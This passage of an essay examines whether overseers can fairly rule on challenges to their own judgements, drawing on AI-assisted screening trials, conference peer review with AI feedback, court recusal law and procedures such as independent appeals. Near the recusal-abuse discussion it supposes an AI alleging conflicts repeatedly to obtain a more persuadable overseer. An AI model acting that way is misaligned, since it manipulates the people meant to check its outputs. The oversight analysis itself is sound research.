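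Another way to use the AI is to show radiologists its findings before any of them has judged the mammogram. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, the AI highlighted suspicious areas for radiologists as they read and selected which mammograms needed a second reader. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial changed too many things at once to show whether seeing the AI's marks early made radiologists more willing to accept them.

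A hospital that records who sits on each panel could test for party bias directly. It would compare how often panels with and without an original reader recall women flagged only by the AI, then spend several years following the women who were not recalled. In Stockholm, the two kinds of panel probably received similar cases because availability decided who sat.

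## Reviewers and editors ruling on challenges to their own decisions

Many computer science conferences let reviewers rule on challenges to their own reviews. Reviewers first score a paper and explain their scores. The authors then write a reply, called a rebuttal, and each reviewer decides whether to change her score. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, uses the reviews and the discussion to recommend acceptance or rejection. The reviewer is a party to the dispute because she wrote the criticism that the authors are answering. Authors nearly always want a higher score, so a reviewer who wrongly keeps her score (a retention error) usually leaves it too low, and one who wrongly changes it (a concession error) usually raises a score that was right.

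### How often a rebuttal changes a score

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) covers NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference then called NIPS. Reviewers submitted 12,154 reviews before the rebuttals and later changed 1,193 (9.8%) of them. The average score moved by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, and the paper concludes that rebuttals may not be very useful.

Other conferences have somewhat higher rates. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, collected several earlier records, including one from ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared scores at ICLR before and after the rebuttals:

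| Conference | Reviews whose score changed |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | 18.7% (17.4% up, 1.3% down) |
| ICLR 2025 | 24.5% (23.1% up, 1.4% down) |

A low rate does not by itself show that reviewers are biased, because nobody knows how many rebuttals deserved a higher score. At the NeurIPS rate, 98 reviews in 1,000 change. If 100 rebuttals deserved a change, the reviewers may have ruled almost perfectly, but if 400 did, they wrongly left at least 302 reviews unchanged.

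Some scores also stay the same because nobody discusses them. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers joined the discussion after the rebuttal for only 34.4% of reviews. At ICLR 2025, authors did not respond to about a third of the reviews whose scores stayed the same. The counts that Kargaran and colleagues published imply that scores rose in 30% of the reviews that authors answered, and in 40% of those where the reviewer joined the discussion. The second figure may be high partly because reviewers who raise a score tend to post a message about it.

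Reviewers may give way to each other more readily than to authors. At ICLR, the best predictors of a score change were the reviewer's first score and the scores of the paper's other reviewers. Many changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had little time to reply. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues. Some of these changes are reasonable, because a colleague's score is evidence about the paper. A randomised trial at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, also found no sign of herding in reviewers' discussions.

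When papers have similar scores, even a modest rate of score changes after rebuttals can affect many decisions. ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, and nearly 20% of those ranked in the top 30% before rebuttals had fallen below that cutoff afterwards.

### The anchoring trial

To find out whether reviewers change their scores too little, a researcher needs to know what they would have given if they had seen everything at the start. Nobody can know this at a real conference, where every rebuttal is different. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a fake paper and recruited 108 computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, to review it. They told participants that the study was about animated figures in papers, and randomly assigned them to two groups of 54:

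1. The control group saw an animated chart in which the paper's method improved a rating by 0.4 points.
2. The other group saw only the first frame of the chart, which showed an improvement of 0.02 points, and scored the paper on that basis.
3. The experimenter then pretended to discover a technical fault and asked this second group to reload the page. The full chart appeared, and participants could revise their reviews.

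Anchoring would leave the revised scores below those of the control group. The fault was nobody's mistake, so a reviewer had no reason to hold it against the authors. The average scores were:

| | First score, weak result | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's on either measure, even though only 15 of the 54 participants (28%) had changed their overall score. Most reviewers can therefore keep their scores after an important correction without the group's scores being measurably too low.

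The trial was too small to settle the question. Liu and colleagues planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25-point difference in the overall score, but scores varied more than they had expected. With the observed variation, the standard formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.7 points, and even with the expected variation it gives about 0.6. Complete anchoring, with nobody revising anything, would have produced a difference of only 0.52 points, so the trial had little better than an even chance of detecting it in the overall score, let alone a partial effect.

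The evaluation score is more informative because the correction affected it more. A randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64% chance of giving a higher evaluation score than a randomly chosen reviewer in the other group gave at first, counting ties as half. After the revisions, that chance was 49% (95% confidence interval: 38% to 59%). This is good evidence that reviewers did not simply stick to their first scores, but some anchoring could remain.

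The result weakens one argument against self-judging, that people cannot properly revise a judgement once they have written it down. It is weaker evidence about disputes, because these reviewers learned that their screen had misled them, which is easier to accept than an author's claim that they misread the paper. They also had no colleagues watching and no authors to answer, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers might defend a position more firmly in front of others. The advocates in the laboratory experiments, by contrast, had argued for a side, and their judgement shifted towards it. Together, the results suggest that an overseer who has publicly argued for her answer is a greater concern than one who has only recorded it.

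### An AI criticises the reviews

At ICLR 2025, reviewers had to rule on criticism of their own reviews before any author replied. The trial described earlier randomly assigned about half of some 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent comments visible only to that reviewer and the conference's organisers. Reviewers revised about 27% of the reviews that received comments, nearly three times the control group's rate, but adopted only about 18% of the individual suggestions.

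The revisions seem to have improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from cases where the reviewer had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The comparison does not measure the average benefit across all reviews, most of which did not change.

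Average score changes did not differ significantly between the feedback and control groups, either before or during the rebuttal period. Reviewers with feedback were slightly more likely to edit at least one score during the rebuttals (31.7% versus 30.6%). The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review assigned feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

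The system did not see the reviewers' scores and was instructed not to comment on them. It mostly asked for more detail. It rarely pointed out a misunderstanding, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that answered the reviewer. The stable scores therefore don't show that the reviewers were stubborn.

One published exchange comes closer to a dispute. A reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then revised her question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. She may have meant this originally, or she may have replaced a failed criticism with a new one. If success is measured by the number of revised reviews, hers counts as a success in either case.

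Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received AI feedback on their reviews and interviewed nine of them. Those who revised mostly added detail or clearer wording, and one described making "some language changes, but not my decisions". Another disliked getting criticism after he had finished his draft and said he would not go back to it. Penda Health solved a similar problem by moving its alerts earlier in the consultation.

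More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews (a correlation of −0.30). They may have been more attached to their judgements, or their reviews may have needed less work. The sample was unusual, since 57% of the reviewers in it said they had revised, about twice the rate in the trial.

### AI reviews in 2026

The next step was to let an AI criticise the paper itself, and its criticisms can directly contradict a reviewer's. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, did this for all 22,977 papers that entered full review. Each paper received at least two human reviews and one labelled AI review, which gave no score or recommendation. Senior committee members and area chairs weighed all the reviews and made the decisions, so a reviewer who disagreed with the AI did not settle the disagreement.

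In a survey of reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Retention errors may explain part of the gap, but there are more innocent explanations. A new flaw does not change the verdict on a paper the reviewer already wanted to reject, and respondents thought the AI reviews gave too much weight to minor issues. Almost half also thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught.

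The survey did not measure how often the AI was right when it disagreed with a reviewer, so it cannot show whether the committee should have listened to the AI more. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers, and their system caught 64% of them, but they did not count false alarms. The survey was also voluntary, with 1,434 responses about AI reviews from a committee of more than 28,000.

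ICLR 2026 took the job of ruling on rebuttals away from reviewers, but only because of an emergency. In November 2025, a fault in the conference's reviewing website exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for about 10,000 papers. Some reviewers then received threats or bribes. ICLR explained at the time that the organisers had frozen the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the rebuttals, and given each paper a new area chair. The new area chairs read the original reviews and everything that authors and reviewers had written since, then judged how the discussion should affect the decision. They could consult two colleagues on difficult cases.

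The new area chairs had neither scored nor handled the papers before, so they were much closer to fresh judges. ICLR (2026) later reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. A conference can evidently reassign these rulings for more than 13,000 papers, with extra work and a longer schedule. But we cannot tell from the reported similarity whether the new judges made fewer mistakes, because they could have reversed many individual decisions, for better or worse, without changing the overall pattern. They were also asked to infer what the discussion would have led to, so they may have reproduced the reviewers' habits instead of correcting them.

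The same conference used software to find references to papers that do not exist. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title, so an area chair checked each flag and the organisers then checked it again. At least three people examined every flagged paper, and authors whose papers were rejected for this reason could appeal. None of the checkers had written the references, so they had no work of their own to defend.

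Other conferences have kept AI further from the final decision. ICML told its 2026 area chairs not to use generative AI in any part of their work, but allowed some reviewers to use it under one of two policies. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes random assignment as a way to compare the two policies' results. NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work alone, with an AI and little guidance, or with an AI and structured guidance. These comparisons can show how AI help changes reviews, but to measure self-judging, a conference would also have to vary who rules when the AI and the reviewer disagree.

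### Appeals against editors and administrators

The NeurIPS 2016 analysis suggested that conferences try a formal appeals process, which would concentrate effort on borderline papers. Academic journals have long had such a process. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, states in its 2011 code of conduct for editors that journals should have a declared mechanism for authors to appeal editorial decisions. The code leaves the design to each journal, so the editor who rejected a paper may also be the first to consider the appeal.

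COPE is stricter about an editor's own research. Under the same code, journals should have a declared process for ensuring unbiased review of papers by their editors and staff. An editor should therefore not decide on her own paper, but she may be able to rule on a challenge to her rejection of someone else's. A practical argument for this difference is that an editor who has overlooked a reviewer's obvious mistake can correct it in minutes, whereas a new editor would have to read the whole file. Letting the original editor rule works less well when the author is complaining about that editor's judgement.

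Wikipedia's administrators are volunteer editors with extra powers, such as blocking users and protecting pages from changes. Under its policy on involved administrators, they should generally not use these powers in disputes in which they have taken part, because they may have a conflict of interest or appear to have one. The community interprets involvement broadly, to include past conflicts with an editor or over a topic, however old. Evidence that involved administrators usually rule correctly would address only the concern about actual conflicts of interest, not the concern about apparent ones.

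An administrator who has dealt with a user or topic only in an administrative role does not count as involved, since otherwise every warning would disqualify the person who gave it. An involved administrator may still act in plain cases, such as obvious vandalism, where any reasonable administrator would do the same. In doubtful cases, the recommended practice is to pass the matter to someone else through a public noticeboard. When a blocked user appeals, a different administrator normally reviews the block.

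Wikipedia's rule thus disqualifies people who have taken a side, but not those who have only handled the case before. At a conference, it would bar a reviewer who had argued that a paper's method was unsound from ruling on the authors' reply. An area chair who had only assigned the reviewers and reminded them of deadlines could still rule on it. The reviewer could also correct their own obvious mistakes, such as overlooking a table, without involving anyone else.

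## What courts do when a judge is a party, and how well it works

Courts drew a line much like Wikipedia's centuries earlier. Judges must usually withdraw from a case (recusal) if they have money at stake in it or once argued one side of it, but they may usually continue if they have only formed an opinion while hearing it. Most clinicians and reviewers who rule on an AI's objections are like the judge who has formed an opinion, so legal practice gives less support for removing them than the well-known maxim that no one should judge their own case suggests.

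### The maxim

The maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* means that no one should be judge in their own cause. Orth (2023) traces it to the Corpus Juris Civilis, a compilation of Roman law. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, notes that an older Roman code seems to derive it from a rule against testifying on one's own behalf. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, in which a college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised without its licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that the college's officers were at once "judges, ministers, and parties". The college also kept part of the fines.

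Vermeule quotes two arguments for the maxim from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The first is that people are presumed to act for their own benefit, so a party is unfit to judge. The second is that even if one party were perfectly fit, fairness would require giving the other side an equal turn. Few people think that an AI system is owed a turn as judge, so in AI oversight the case against self-judging depends mainly on accuracy, and on fairness to the patients, authors and others whom the ruling affects.

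### Money, earlier roles and opinions

Courts are strictest when a judge has a financial interest in the case. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside rulings that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares, even though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. The Lords then considered the case themselves and also decided for the company.

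The financial interest can also be indirect. In *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986), a state supreme court justice took part in a decision against an insurance company while his own similar lawsuit was pending. The decision set a precedent that would help his case. The US Supreme Court held that his participation had denied the company due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

An earlier role in the same matter can disqualify a judge who has nothing to gain. In *In re Murchison* (1955), a Michigan judge questioned witnesses in secret as a one-man grand jury, accused two of them of contempt, and then tried and convicted them himself. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2016) explains how the Court relied on that decision in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*. As a district attorney in the 1980s, Ronald Castille had approved a request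 to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Decades later, a lower court lifted the death sentence because prosecutors had withheld evidence. Castille, by then the state's chief justice, refused to withdraw from the case and joined the decision that reinstated the sentence.

In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Castille should have stepped aside (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2016). The majority feared retention errors, because a former prosecutor might, consciously or not, avoid appearing to have been wrong. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that Castille had not prejudged the question before him. He reasoned that Castille had decided as a prosecutor whether to seek the death penalty, but had to decide as a judge whether Williams could reopen the case over the withheld evidence. The distinction has some force, but someone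 invested in a conclusion may also resist new questions that threaten it.

Courts treat opinions that a judge forms while hearing a case much more leniently, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Liteky v. United States* (1994) shows. In 1983 a federal judge convicted a Catholic priest, Father Bourgeois, over a protest at a military base. In 1991 the same judge presided over the trial of Bourgeois and others for spilling blood on walls there. The defendants complained that in the earlier trial the judge had been impatient and hostile, cut short political speeches, and imposed an excessive sentence.

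The Supreme Court held that the judge could stay. Rulings alone almost never justify recusal. Opinions based on what a judge learned in the current case or an earlier one justify it only if they reveal favouritism or hostility so deep that fair judgement would be impossible. Justice Scalia explained that an unfavourable view counts as bias only if it is wrongful, because the person does not deserve it, because it rests on knowledge the judge should not have, or because it is excessive. A judge who learned of an obscure religious sect during a trial and came to hate all its members would have to withdraw, even though the hatred began in court.

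### Why courts look at risk

The losing side did not have to prove that the judge was biased in any of these cases. One reason is that a single ruling is very weak evidence of bias. Suppose half the judges who own shares in a company are swayed by them, and that swayed judges find for the company 80% of the time while the others do so 50% of the time. If one of these judges finds for the company, the probability that the judge is one of the swayed ones rises only from 50% to 62%. A court rarely has a long series of comparable rulings to examine, so it looks at the judge's circumstances instead.

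American law has two versions of this approach. Under the constitutional test, a court asks whether the circumstances create too great a risk of actual bias. A federal statute goes further and requires a judge to withdraw whenever "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Under *Liteky*, the statute's concern is "not the reality of bias or prejudice but its appearance". In *Refocusing Recusals*, Marbes gives the usual reason for caring about appearances, which is that courts control neither the army nor the budget and so depend on the public's willingness to accept their decisions.

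Both tests remove some judges who would have ruled fairly, including half of the shareholders in the example. They are also vague. In a 2009 dissent, Roberts called the constitutional standard amorphous and warned that a remedy is sometimes worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

AI developers can sometimes do better than courts. Appearances matter little when a rater compares two anonymous answers. A developer can also measure how much bias a prior position causes, whereas a court has to guess from one case. To do this, the developer gives thousands of similar disputes with known answers to raters who already hold a view and to raters who don't, and compares their judgments.

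### Clinicians and raters under these rules

The table pairs each kind of involvement with a similar situation in AI oversight. The third and fourth rows draw on the Wisconsin rules that Thorley (2019) describes in *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*.

| The judge's involvement | What courts usually require | A similar case in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Withdraw | An engineer whose bonus depends on a release rules on an AI's safety warning about it |
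| Earlier work for one side | Withdraw | An engineer who spent months arguing for the release rules on the warning |
| Earlier ruling in the same case, now on appeal | Withdraw from the appeal | A doctor hears a formal complaint about her own diagnosis |
| Public statement committing the judge on the issue | Withdraw | A rater who campaigns against vaccines compares answers about vaccines |
| Opinion formed while hearing the case | Stay | A doctor rules on an AI's warning during a consultation |

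Under *Liteky*, a clinician who has just made a diagnosis would normally be free to rule, because she formed her view by examining the patient as part of her job. The decision also suggests that she should hand the case over if, for example, she dislikes the patient or is so sure of her diagnosis that no test result could change her mind.

The legal categories are harder to apply to a rater who brings a false belief to the task. Courts are more suspicious of opinions formed outside the case, but under *Liteky* an outside source does not establish bias by itself, since every judge brings general knowledge to work. Because the categories sort opinions by source and strength, a false belief picked up innocently and held calmly would pass. A developer who cares about accuracy therefore needs more than these categories to choose its raters.

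*Liteky* is also a weaker precedent for the clinician than it appears. That judge had formed opinions about other people's conduct, whereas a clinician whose diagnosis is challenged by an AI must judge whether she herself made a mistake. Courts handle a judge's possible mistakes in two stages. A lawyer can ask the trial judge to reconsider a ruling, which corrects obvious slips quickly and cheaply. If the judge refuses, the lawyer can appeal to other judges. Most AI oversight has an equivalent of reconsideration but not of appeal.

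### Judges who rule on their own bias

When a lawyer asks a judge to withdraw, that same judge often decides the request. Vermeule describes the practice in American federal courts, where higher courts review such decisions deferentially and nobody can review a Supreme Court justice's decision about their own recusal. The usual defence is that a second judge would cause delay and know less about the case. But letting the judge decide repeats the original problem, because the judge is now a party to a dispute about their own impartiality.

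Marbes argues that judges are poorly placed to settle such disputes because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A judge who wants to know whether she is biased looks inward for signs, such as a wish to favour one side.
2. Bias often works without the person's awareness, so she may find nothing whether or not she is biased.
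3. She takes the absence of signs as evidence that she is impartial.
4. Outsiders cannot see her thoughts. They look at her circumstances and conduct, such as a large donation followed by a favourable ruling, and infer bias.
5. Since she believes that she sees the case as it is, she concludes that her critics must be the biased ones.

The third and fifth steps are the kind of circular reasoning that Christensen's principle of Independence rules out.

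The psychological evidence for the blind spot is fairly direct. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow airport travellers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average tended to insist that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how bias could have affected those ratings. The disputants in Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiments likewise expected bias only from their opponents.

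Judges also tend to rate themselves highly. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges at a conference how often higher courts overturned their decisions compared with those of the other judges there. About 88% placed themselves in the better half. This shows general overconfidence, but it doesn't show that judges are blind to a particular conflict of interest.

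Marbes's main example is *Caperton v. Massey* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered a coal company to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, the company's chief executive spent more than $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's supreme court. Benjamin repeatedly refused to withdraw from the case and voted to overturn the award. The US Supreme Court held that the risk of bias was too high, without finding that he was actually biased.

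Marbes thinks that most judges who refuse to withdraw sincerely believe they are impartial, though some may be less than honest. A refusal alone cannot show whether the judge was sincere or impartial. Buhai (2011) surveyed federal appeals between 1980 and 2007 against judges' refusals to withdraw. According to Thorley, between 0.8% and 19.2% of these appeals succeeded, depending on the grounds. Appeals offer only limited help, because such low rates could mean either that most refusals were right or that higher courts deferred too much. Buhai also found that the rules worked quite differently in different parts of the country, which suggests that local habits matter as well as the facts of each case.

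### Letters to judges in Wisconsin and Texas

Thorley ran what he describes as the first randomised field experiment on judges in active cases. Many American states elect their judges, and attorneys often donate to the campaigns of judges before whom they later appear. Thorley and his colleagues tested what happens when someone points this out:

1. Each week they searched new civil cases for attorneys who had given at least $200 to the presiding judge's campaign. They kept only cases in which the judge had done little work, when withdrawing would cost least.
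2. They randomly chose some of these judges to receive a letter from the "Judicial Integrity Project" at a Fordham University research centre. The letter named the attorney and the amount, and asked the judge to withdraw.
3. They followed the court records for at least two months to see what the judges and attorneys did.

The main results come from 60 cases in Wisconsin, where the donations averaged $331. The percentages are weighted because some cases had a higher chance of receiving a letter than others:

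| | No letter (32 cases) | Letter (28 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge withdrew | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Judge disclosed the donation | 0% | 31.9% |
| Case moved to another judge without a recusal | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| Donor attorney left the case | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| An opposing attorney asked the judge to withdraw | 0% | 0% |

The letters clearly made judges more likely to disclose the donation. They had no detectable effect on whether judges withdrew, but the sample was small. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Thorley estimated an increase of 1.8 percentage points in the withdrawal rate, with a standard error of 5.3. The true effect could range from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 12.

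Thorley also tracked 210 similar cases outside the experiment. In these and the 32 cases without a letter, nobody prompted the judges. They withdrew in 14 of the 242 cases (about 6%), sometimes for unrelated reasons, and Thorley found no case in which they had disclosed the donation. Wisconsin's rules do not require a judge to withdraw solely because of a lawful donation, so staying on was usually permissible. Failing to disclose the donation is harder to defend, because under the commentary on those rules, judges should disclose anything the lawyers might consider relevant to recusal, even if the judge sees no real basis for withdrawing.

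Disclosure is supposed to help by letting the other side object. In the eight Wisconsin cases where a judge disclosed the donation after receiving a letter, no opposing attorney asked the judge to withdraw. Eight cases cannot establish much, since even if 30% of attorneys would normally object, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no objections. Some attorneys may also have thought a few hundred dollars was too little to matter.

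Thorley gives several reasons to expect that attorneys won't ask a judge to withdraw, even when the conflict is serious. The request may offend the judge, who will probably refuse and then decide the case. One Texas attorney said of a judge he would have liked to remove, "I knew that he wouldn't, so why risk it?" Attorneys also return to the same courtrooms, and some in the study had more than 20 cases before one judge in two years. They may also have donated to other judges themselves.

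The Texas part of the experiment, in Harris County, was less informative. None of the 17 judges who received letters withdrew, and no judge withdrew in the 53 control cases. One judge disclosed a donation. In October 2016, a lawyer for the county's courts wrote that judges could not consider such requests, and that some of them had reported the letters. Judges in the control group may therefore have known about the experiment, so Thorley relies mainly on the Wisconsin results.

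The experiment measured what judges did about conflicts of interest, so it cannot show whether the judges who stayed on the case made worse decisions. But it gives reason to doubt that an organisation can rely on overseers to notice their own conflicts, or on people who depend on those overseers to object.

Clear thresholds may work better than discretion. Thorley cites a study of an Alabama law that required judges to withdraw if a party or attorney had donated more than $4,000. The state never enforced the law, but recusal was 450% more likely in cases above the threshold. Larger donations might have made judges more cautious anyway, so the threshold may explain only part of the difference.

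### When a party may judge after all

Sometimes every available judge is a party. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over laws that had cancelled their pay rises, and any federal judge who heard the case would have had a financial interest in it. The Supreme Court heard it under the rule of necessity. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes this rule as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". The justices ruled for the judges on some of the disputed years and against them on others.

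Vermeule doubts that the rule was necessary there, because the Court could have declined the case and left the judges to seek redress through politics. He thinks the better defence is that such lawsuits protect courts from politicians who might cut judges' pay in retaliation. A lone clinician on a night shift has a stronger claim of necessity, since the patient needs a decision and nobody else can make it. A hospital cannot claim necessity if an uninvolved colleague is available.

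Courts also allow one body to investigate a case and then decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor challenged a Wisconsin board that could investigate doctors, bring charges against them, hear the charges and suspend their licences. The board resembled the college in Bonham's Case, but the Supreme Court held that combining these functions did not by itself create an unconstitutional risk of bias. Forbidding the combination would have disrupted too many government bodies that worked well. As a compromise, federal agencies have different staff investigate and judge at the lower levels but allow the heads of the agency to do both.

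For Vermeule, exceptions like these are so common that the maxim is a "misleading half-truth". Someone always has the last word, he argues, and whoever has it also rules on the limits of their own power. Even where an impartial judge is available, he thinks that impartiality is only one benefit among several, and that institutions must weigh it against the others:

- **Cost.** In local tennis tournaments, players call the balls on their own side of the net until the final rounds, because referees for every match would cost too much. Each player has some reason to be fair, since the opponent can retaliate, but self-serving calls become more common towards the end of a match.
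- **Expertise.** Medieval English juries came from the neighbourhood and often knew about the case. Modern courts exclude such jurors, which reduces bias but also loses what they know.
- **Independence.** The authors of the US Constitution let members of Congress set their own pay, partly because state governments could otherwise have used pay to control them. An outside judge of clinicians' decisions could likewise become a way for managers to control clinicians.
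- **Motivation.** People with a stake in a decision may work harder on it than a neutral person would.

Recusal can also be abused. Van Orsdol (2023), in *Reining in Recusals*, argues that litigants have turned it into a weapon and proposes changes to how higher courts review it. Thorley describes a Utah rule that requires a judge to withdraw if an attorney has donated more than $50, so an attorney can avoid a judge they dislike by making a small donation. Similarly, in AI oversight, if an AI could have an overseer replaced by alleging a conflict of interest, it could keep objecting until it got one who was easier to persuade.

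Vermeule advises adding safeguards only while the benefits of each one outweigh its drawbacks, and he admits that this balancing is imprecise. His argument does not show that parties usually judge well. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, one possible safeguard is to send the 260 disagreements to a fresh judge. An overseer who accepts 40% of the AI's correct objections and 10% of its mistaken ones rules correctly in 144 of them (55%). A fresh judge who knew less about the patients but was right in 70% of disagreements would rule correctly in 182. The clinic would avoid 38 mistakes but need 260 extra rulings, or about seven for each mistake avoided. But if the overseer accepted 75% of the correct objections and 25% of the mistaken ones, she would rule correctly in 195 disagreements, and the same fresh judge would make 13 more mistakes than she would.

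## Rules and procedures that take the ruling away from the party

A clinic that sends every disagreement to a new judge needs another qualified person each time. Other organisations limit a party's influence more selectively. American health plans change the judge only on appeal, an EU law will require two people to confirm certain AI identifications, and forensic laboratories control what each examiner knows. The social network X lets partisans vote on corrections to posts, but publishes only those that opposing sides support.

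### A different person decides the appeal

When an American employer's health plan refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient can appeal, and a federal regulation (29 CFR 2560.503-1) restricts who may hear the appeal. The government's online text, eCFR's *Claims procedure*, sets these conditions:

1. The reviewer must be neither the person who refused the claim nor that person's subordinate.
2. She must not defer to the refusal.
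3. She must consider everything the patient submits, including material that the first decision-maker never saw.
4. If the refusal rested on a medical judgement, she must consult a qualified health professional who did not advise on the refusal and does not work under anyone who did.

The conditions cover group health plans and plans that pay disability benefits. Other plans, such as pensions, must offer a "full and fair review", but the regulation does not bar the original decision-maker from conducting it.

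In AI oversight, a similar rule would replace the judge in the fourth step of the protocol, and only when someone contests the ruling. It should mainly reduce retention errors, because the new judge did not make the refusal and has no need to defend it. The ban on subordinates matters in a hospital, where the easiest colleague to ask is often a junior doctor who would have to contradict her supervisor.

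Only patients can appeal, and they appeal only refusals, so no second person reviews a payment that the plan should have refused. Likewise, if an AI could appeal against its overseer but nobody could appeal against the AI, reviewers would see the overseer's retention errors (wrongly ruling for herself) but never her concession errors (wrongly ruling for the AI). The reviewer also still acts for the plan, so for disability benefits the regulation forbids plans to base anyone's hiring or pay on how likely they are to support refusals.

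The main drawback is delay. A plan has up to 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal, generally 30 days if the patient is waiting for treatment, and 45 days for a disability claim, which it can extend. Changing the judge also does not guarantee better rulings. In breast screening, separate arbiters dismissed most of the AI's early warnings of cancer.

### Two people confirm an identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face on video to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which could exempt many of the most likely uses.

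The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, including Article 14.

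Requiring two confirmations guards against automation bias. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If they err independently, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but they will also confirm only 81% of true ones. If the checkers initially believed that the person was someone else, the rule would reduce concession errors and increase retention errors. Requiring a second confirmation also doubles the work on every match that the first checker confirms.

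The benefit shrinks if the same thing misleads both checkers. Suppose half of all false matches have a high similarity score, and each checker wrongly confirms 40% of those and none of the others. Each checker still confirms 20% of all false matches, but both confirm 8%, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

Similarity scores seem to mislead people in this way. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with photographs of possible matches. They thought candidates looked more like the culprit when the software had supposedly given them a higher score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one as the culprit. Two checkers who see the same score could easily agree on the same innocent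 person. Article 14(5) requires separate checks, but it does not require anyone to hide the score, or the first checker's conclusion, from the second.

### Controlling what the examiner knows

Forensic scientists have worked on this problem since a mistake in 2004, when the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had no part in them. The US Justice Department's inspectors concluded that the examiners had reasoned in a circle. After seeing Mayfield's print, they found features in the blurred Madrid print that were not there. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI laboratory then moved towards a linear approach, in which examiners study the print from the evidence before they see the suspect's.

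In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records what she sees before she receives the suspect's print for comparison. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that applies to any expert judgement and orders the relevant information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist examines the body before reading other people's accounts of the death.

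An overseer could follow the same order by examining the patient before she sees the AI's answer. This should reduce concession errors, because the AI's answer can't influence what she observes. But the clinician trials suggested that committing to a diagnosis first can make people slower to accept a correction. Forensic practice suggests a partial solution, because the examiner commits to a description of the mark first and to a verdict later. A clinician could likewise record the stiff neck before seeing the AI's analysis and leave the diagnosis until afterwards. She would then have less to defend, but nobody could count her retention and concession errors without a diagnosis recorded beforehand.

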